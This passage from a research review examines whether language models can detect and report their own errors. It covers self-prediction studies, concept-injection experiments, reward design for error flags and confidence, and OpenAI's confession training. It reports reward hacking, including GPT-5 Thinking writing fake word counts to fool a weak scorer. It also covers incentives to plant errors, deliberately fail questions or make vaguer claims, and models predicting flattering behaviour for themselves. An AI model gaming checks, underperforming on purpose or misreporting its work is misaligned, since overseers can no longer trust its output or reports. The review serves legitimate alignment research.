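where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For accuracy the share was only about 4%, so even perfect self-knowledge could have added little to general knowledge of what is difficult.

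The share was much higher, up to about 97%, in two evaluations of agents that had to follow a company's policies. Models that saw the test items predicted their own behaviour better than they predicted AI agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 against −0.09 in the first evaluation and 0.22 against 0.02 in the second. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves did better in the first evaluation (0.24) and about as well in the second (0.21). The models also saw only how each task began, which makes a long interaction hard to predict.

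Naming the model made its predictions more flattering. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, which improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour.

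These results are evidence against relying on a model's general description of where it goes wrong, but weaker evidence against relying on its judgment of a particular claim. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a rate over hundreds of situations may not be represented anywhere in the model's activity as it answers. That activity could still represent a weak memory of a single fact, such as Einstein's professorship.

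### Detecting a change inside the model

Experimenters can also alter a model's internal activity and ask it what changed. Because they made the change themselves, they know exactly what the right answer is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected patterns associated with known concepts. Models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally doing best. Lindsey concludes that current models have some awareness of their internal states, but it is highly unreliable and depends on context.

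Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, built a stricter version and tried it on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The procedure takes a question from an existing benchmark, alters one part of the model's activity, and asks the model whether anything changed, how sure it is, where the change was and what kind of change it was. Ferrara compares the replies with three controls:

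- **Sham runs** change nothing, so a model that always reports a change gets no credit.
- **Random changes** disturb the activity without targeting a particular part, to show whether the model is only noticing general disruption. They are meant to affect the output as much as the real change does, but Ferrara achieved this match for only one model.
- **A text-only observer**, a separate copy of the model with unaltered activity, sees only the visible text. Its score shows how much a reader could infer from the output.

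Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from two of the models, the reports distinguished altered runs from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara calculates that any advantage over guessing is below 0.0015. The AUROC excludes replies that the software couldn't read, and counting those as reports of no change made the result slightly worse than chance.

The failure came more from reporting than from missing information. Qwen2.5 7B almost always said that nothing had changed, while Mistral 7B almost always said that something had. Yet linear probes on the same activity identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At later layers, the probes made no mistakes on the 48 test cases. A version of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report such changes got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right, so the procedure can detect the ability when a model has it.

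Qwen's stated confidence also helped somewhat to distinguish altered runs from sham runs, even though its yes-or-no reply was the same in both. Its confidence averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on sham runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. A study that collected only yes-or-no replies would have missed this difference. However, the AUROC was the highest of eight models' results, so the finding needs repeating.

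When Ferrara asked which layer the change was in, the models declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 trials. Another 129 replies were unusable, and only 88 contained a guess, too few to measure how well the models could locate the change. A layer is also a different kind of location from a claim. A model that can't tell layer 16 from layer 20 might still recognize that claim 5 rests on a weaker memory than claim 4.

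A comment on the online essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a test closer to locating an error. The experimenter injects a concept while the model reads one of five sentences, then asks which sentence it was. Accuracy increased with model size. The commenter argues that a right answer requires real access to internal states, but the injection might make the model pay more attention to that sentence and name it because it stands out.

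Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), even human introspection has no settled account. Some philosophers and psychologists tie it closely to consciousness, and others consider it an elaborate illusion. Harvey Lederman, who helped write the strict definition and found no introspection in the temperature experiment, later tested injections with Kyle Mahowald. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), gives detection rates of up to 53.9% for Qwen3 235B and 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, with no false alarms. Lederman was astonished that models could detect the injections. But naming the concept seemed to rely on a separate mechanism, because an injected concept tends to turn up in the model's next output anyway.

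Singh and colleagues are more sceptical. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input, which suggests that the models detect anything unusual rather than internal changes in particular. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of injection experiments and calls the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection, but notes that outsiders can't directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection, the leading companies' own models.

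Even clear success at detecting injected changes wouldn't show that a model knows where its own mistakes are. An injected change can leave the answer right, and an ordinary mistake involves no outside interference. Failure wouldn't settle the question either, because little in a model's training would have taught it to report tampering.

### A test at the level of location

Most of these tests concern a whole question, a general habit or a change to the model, not which part of an answer is wrong. Obeso and colleagues did score individual entities in their transfer test, but they didn't match the detectors for ability or limit comparisons to entities in the same response.

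*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026, not the Song who ran the temperature experiment) compared reviewers on the same 30 documents, which were code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted 150 errors in them, and reviewers had to list the errors and their locations. Opus in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in F1, although they found partly different errors. But Opus had not made the planted errors, so it had no private information about making them. The study also doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

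A direct test would use natural errors and have each model judge both its own responses and the other's:

1. Choose two models, A and B, that are about equally accurate on the task and equally good at finding errors in a third model's responses.
2. Have each write long responses to the same questions. Split the responses into claims, and have annotators who don't know the author check them against outside sources.
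3. Give both models every response in full, including any reasoning, with the same label for who wrote it. This matters because models judge text differently when it appears as their own.
4. Have both models give every claim an error score, using the same request.
5. Calculate the AUROC within each response that has both right and wrong claims, then average over responses.

The within-response AUROCs might come out like this (the figures are invented):

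| Judge | A's responses | B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.66 | 0.68 |

On A's responses, A beats B by 0.06, which could look like privileged access. But A also beats B by 0.02 on B's responses, so A is simply the better judge overall. The advantage of being the author is

author advantage = ½ × [(0.72 − 0.66) + (0.68 − 0.70)] = 0.02

An 80% chance of detecting an advantage as small as 0.02 would take roughly 1,100 responses from each model, if each response has ten claims and two errors, as the Einstein answer does. It would take fewer if the two judges tended to find the same responses easy.

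Even when A and B are matched on overall ability, they know different things. A's errors are concentrated where A's knowledge is poor, so B will know some of the answers that A got wrong. Researchers could ask B separately where Einstein became a full professor in 1911. If B answers Prague, it can catch the error in claim 5 from knowledge alone, which puts A at a disadvantage in the comparison. If B answers Vienna, like A, B's uncertainty may stand in for A's and hide any private information that A has. Neither group of claims gives a neutral comparison, so researchers should report the results for both.

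The test also needs a baseline that ranks claims by difficulty cues alone. Repeating the test with probes on each model's activity would separate the information in that activity from the information available from its judgements.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Authors beat matched observers and the difficulty baseline | Good evidence of privileged access that helps locate errors |
| Authors and observers draw, and both beat the baseline | The models can locate errors, but any private information is unused, redundant or too weak to detect |
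| Authors, observers and the baseline all draw | The judgements may rest entirely on difficulty cues |
| Observers beat authors | Authors tend to accept their own mistakes again, which could hide some privileged access |
| Authors have an advantage with probes but not with stated judgements | The activity contains private information that the models don't report |

A draw would be more informative if researchers also set a limit on how large an undetected advantage could be, as in Ferrara's analysis. If authors won, researchers would still have to check whether the authors were just responding to their own writing style. They could have a third model reword every claim without changing its meaning, then run the test again. It would be hard to attribute a surviving advantage to style, but the loss of the advantage would be ambiguous, because rewording also changes the hidden states the author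 computes as it reads. The private signal might also reflect how consistently the author would give the same answer, rather than whether the answer is right.

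## Training a model on reports of its own errors

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to report its errors. The model produces many reports, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A report can earn the same score whether the model recognised an error or has a habit such as flagging everything. A loophole that only occasionally makes a test result misleading can therefore become the main thing a model learns in training.

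### How the penalty sets the number of flags

Suppose the reward is 1 for each flag on a real error, −c for each flag on a correct claim, and 0 for a claim without a flag. If a claim has a chance p of being wrong, the expected reward for flagging it is

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Suppose a model has written 1,000 claims and correctly estimates the chance of error in each: 80% for 100 claims, 40% for another 100, and 5% for the remaining 800. On average, 160 will be wrong. The table shows what happens if the model flags every claim for which flagging raises its expected score, and no others.

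| Penalty c | Threshold | Flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 200 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1,000 | 16% | 100% |

The model's knowledge and the AUROC of its estimates are the same in every row. If training raises recall from 50% to 75%, the model may have learned only that false alarms carry little penalty, and nothing new about its errors. Comparing recall at the same precision before and after training would help to rule this out.

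The same algebra applies when a model has to decide whether to answer at all. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. A fixed penalty sets a single threshold, but someone checking a drug dose will want a stricter one than someone writing a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead describes a method that lets the user state the threshold in the prompt, and reports being the first to successfully train a single model to follow different thresholds.

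The flag reward also encourages the model to plant errors, which is a worse problem than the choice of threshold. A flagged error earns 1, while a correct claim without a flag earns nothing. A separate reward b for correct claims prevents this only if b is at least 1 + c. If b is smaller, a flagged claim earns more when it is wrong (1) than when it is right (b − c).

### Why honest probabilities pay

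A model can also report a probability for each claim instead of a flag. A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest, on average, when the stated probability equals the real one. The Brier score becomes such a reward with a minus sign in front. If a claim has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward rises until q reaches p and then falls. When the chance of being right is 70%, the average reward is −0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, −0.25 for 50%, and −0.30 for 100%.

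Some rewards that look reasonable encourage a model to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a model that reports confidence q receives a reward of q when it is right and 1 − q when it is wrong. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.58 when it honestly reports 70% and 0.70 when it reports 100%.

For a given answer, a proper scoring rule maximizes expected reward when the model reports its confidence honestly, but the model also chooses the answer. If its stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right, the expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p). This is lowest, at −0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1. A model that assigns similar probabilities to Vienna and Prague could therefore improve its expected score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "Atlantis", with zero confidence.

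Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward of 1 for a right answer. The expected total is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest confidence. They prove that other proper scoring rules work in the same way if they are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. The logarithmic score has no bound, because a confident error can cost any amount, and it can make a deliberately wrong answer worthwhile.

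The relative weights also matter. If the Brier term counts double, the expected total is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below a half. The model then scores higher by deliberately failing any question it would otherwise get right less than half the time. Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 3B, using questions about supplied documents after removing some of the documents. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

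| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers + double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. A model that had learned to fail could reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another, so a model doesn't always discover an incentive to fail during training.

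In long answers, a model can avoid errors more subtly, by making vaguer claims. Teaching a model to locate its errors requires a reward that applies to parts of an answer, and *LoVeC* does this by having the model write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. But when the model writes a biography, it also chooses what to claim. "Einstein became a full professor in Vienna in 1911" might have a 34% chance of being right, and "Einstein held a professorship in 1911" a 95% chance. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the first would earn 0.12 on average and the second 0.90. Training could therefore improve the confidence scores while making the answer vaguer.

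One way to prevent this is to keep the claims fixed. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model received answers with each claim labeled correct or incorrect, and rewrote only the confidence scores and the reasons for them. It gave correct claims scores above 0.8 and incorrect ones scores near 0. It was told to write first-person reasons that reflect the writer's own certainty, even though the scores came from the labels. A model trained on these examples may learn to sound introspective and give plausible reasons for doubts that played no part in its answer.

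### Three fine-tuning experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions of the same kind, some with missing documents. The last column of the table shows the average over six other datasets.

| Reward | Right answers | AUROC | ECE | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
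| Right answers + Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Calibration became almost perfect on the training task, but the ranking of right and wrong answers improved much less. The trained stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 on that task, slightly below the 0.72 for token confidence in the model trained only to answer correctly. The reward may therefore have mostly taught the model to state information that was already in its probabilities. On the other datasets, however, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.60.

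In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether it knew each answer. They trained the model with a reward that depends on both replies.

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers incorrectly | 0 | 1 |

If "doesn't know" counts as a flag, this is the flag reward with c = 1 and b = 2, the minimum that removes the gain from being wrong. To train the model, Park and colleagues made many copies of it, each with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on both kinds of question, and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

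In another experiment, the model was rewarded only for the match between its two replies. It then answered "I don't know" to every trivia question and truthfully reported that it didn't know. With a lower learning rate the collapse was milder, but the smallest model's accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%.

The joint reward raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 from 0.67 to 0.75 at 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.60 to 0.75 at 3 billion, and from 0.68 to 0.75 at 7 billion. The two larger models also became much more accurate, and a change in accuracy alone can affect type 2 measures. The smallest model's result is easier to interpret because its accuracy fell by one percentage point while its AUROC rose. Training that model for calibration with an existing method cut its ECE from 80% to 8% but raised its AUROC only to 0.70.

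Park and colleagues tested whether the model was only recognising famous subjects. They taught the smallest model half of a set of questions about invented events, then used ordinary trivia to train it to report its knowledge. Its type 2 d′, which measures how well its "yes" and "no" replies separated right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.20 to 0.65 on the invented events. Fame can't explain this rise, since the events were made up. But the model answered about half the questions correctly, presumably mostly the half it had been taught, so it may have recognised which questions it had seen.

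In the third experiment, the model judged finished answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3 4B on seven tasks, using three methods and the same data. For mathematics and trivia, the training data included the model's own right and wrong answers, each followed by a question asking whether it was correct. The score for these two was P(True), with "yes" and "no" as the options. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, the score was the probability of the chosen option. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

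| Further training | Right answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Proper scoring rules help explain the difference. Supervised training raises the log-probability of the correct verdict, which amounts to using the logarithmic score. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. For a model that replies "yes" with probability q, this is the same as the improper reward described above, so it pushes q towards 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues sorted the trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After reinforcement learning, the fourth-lowest group had an average confidence of 0.00, but 30% of its answers were right. After supervised training, the corresponding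 group had an average confidence of 0.31, and 23% of its answers were right.

After reinforcement learning, AUROC was unchanged and ECE improved slightly. These results are milder than the study's summary, which says that reinforcement learning degraded the reliability of confidence. However, the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show how much harm the earlier training did.

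Confidence scores that are more spread out also give users more control. In one application, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which it looked up documents from 25% to only 31% for the original model, but from 2% to 84% for the supervised one.

Supervised training raised AUROC on trivia from 0.829 to 0.908 even though the model became slightly less accurate, so greater skill doesn't explain the gain. But the training and test questions came from the same seven tasks, and the model could have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong on those tasks.

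Training can also use a model's report on its errors without rewarding the report itself. In training based on the Thought-ICS loop, Samanta and colleagues had a model write several new continuations from just before the step it had named as wrong, then trained it using the rewards for those continuations. On a set of programming problems, the model learned two to three times as fast as with ordinary reinforcement learning or with restarts at random steps. The model would gain nothing by planting an easy error, because only correct solutions earn a reward.

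### What a model learns about its accuracy

To examine what this kind of training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained each of ten small open models to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic before it answered. They trained a linear probe on the final hidden state together with adapters inside the model, then tested it on question categories left out of training.

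The researchers measured accuracy on a question as the probability the original model gave to the correct option. They compared the predictions with this accuracy and with output consistency, which is first-token confidence calculated over the answer options. Output consistency is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

An invented example with four cities, where Prague is correct, shows how the two can differ.

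| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Prague 0.97, the others 0.01 each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Vienna 0.97, the others 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| All four 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this increase may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

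The predictions followed consistency more closely in medicine and accuracy more closely in arithmetic. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, they had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which closely resembled the harder multiplications and easy additions in the training data, whereas the medical test used new topics such as ophthalmology. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when the models were tested on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

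A score can correlate well with accuracy either way, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. But a score that follows consistency can't separate the first two rows of the table. Qwen3.5 9B predicted high accuracy on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted less than the 25% it would get by guessing. Training on a subject therefore doesn't give a model a general ability to detect confident errors, which are the errors readers most need to be warned about.

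Like Cheang and colleagues, Yax and colleagues point out that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and they suggest that this may limit what it can know from the inside. They compare consistency to first-person knowledge, since the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy near the training material to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record. If this comparison is right, accuracy near the training material, the signal that catches confident errors, needs no special access. Consistency isn't necessarily private either, because an observer can estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly.

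Some confident errors may still be detectable. The experiment used small models that answered without reasoning and made their predictions before answering. A model that rereads a finished claim might detect a conflict with something else it has learned. The adapters also left the trained models unable to answer questions, so each was effectively a separate detector built from the original model.

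### Confessions

Most of the schemes above reward the answer and the report together. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward them separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it cheated.

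OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke behaviour such as cheating, breaking instructions and making things up. The average false-negative rate was 4.4%. This is the share of all cases in which the model both failed to comply and didn't confess. It isn't the share of failures that went unconfessed, which is

unconfessed share of failures = 4.4% / share of cases with a failure

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, so the share of failures the model left unreported depends on how often it failed. That share would be about 9% if the model failed in half of all cases, and about 44% if it failed in a tenth. The 4.4% would also fall if the model failed less often, even if it became no more honest. OpenAI's announcement gives the rate among failures alone for only one experiment, on sentence lengths, in which the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

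In that experiment, the scoring model was bad at counting words, and GPT-5 Thinking learned to exploit this. When asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences regardless of their actual length. It then admitted in its confession that it had missed the required counts. As training went on, the answers fooled the scoring model more often, while the confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model scored them.

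*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the difference in effort between solving a task properly and confessing honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a cheat. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. A false denial might also fool the scorer half the time, but an honest confession that points to the cheat is easy to write and check. If the scorer accepts the confession more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

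A model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives, so false alarms matter too. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, most confessions were accurate before the training, and this changed little afterward.

### Errors not noticed and errors not reported

The argument for honest confessions assumes that the model has evidence of what it did wrong. In the letter example it did, because it had acknowledged in its reasoning that the word counts might not be exact. It may have no such evidence about claim 8 of the Einstein answer. If the model firmly believes that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, an honest confession will not mention the claim. The scorer has no answer key during this training, so it will reward the confession if it shares the belief.

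According to OpenAI, in almost all the missed confessions, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The comparison by Barak and colleagues also suggests that training mainly affected reporting. When the model had behaved badly, the largest change was from saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred to admitting it had broken an instruction. In those cases, the model had at least considered the problem before training.

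To distinguish errors a model noticed but didn't report from errors it didn't notice, researchers could look for signs that it had noticed an error before anyone asked for a report. The model might have expressed doubt in its reasoning, or a probe might give the claim a high error score. If training increases reports only of errors with such signs, the model has probably become more willing to report. If the model also reports more errors without such signs, and raises no more false alarms, it may be noticing more errors. It may also have learned from the training labels which topics it gets wrong, so the test should use topics that those labels didn't cover. The absence of a sign is only weak evidence that the model hadn't noticed an error, since a probe can miss information that the model has.

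A confessing model can draw on the internal activity behind its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues want to measure how much this helps by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. They had not yet made that comparison when they wrote.
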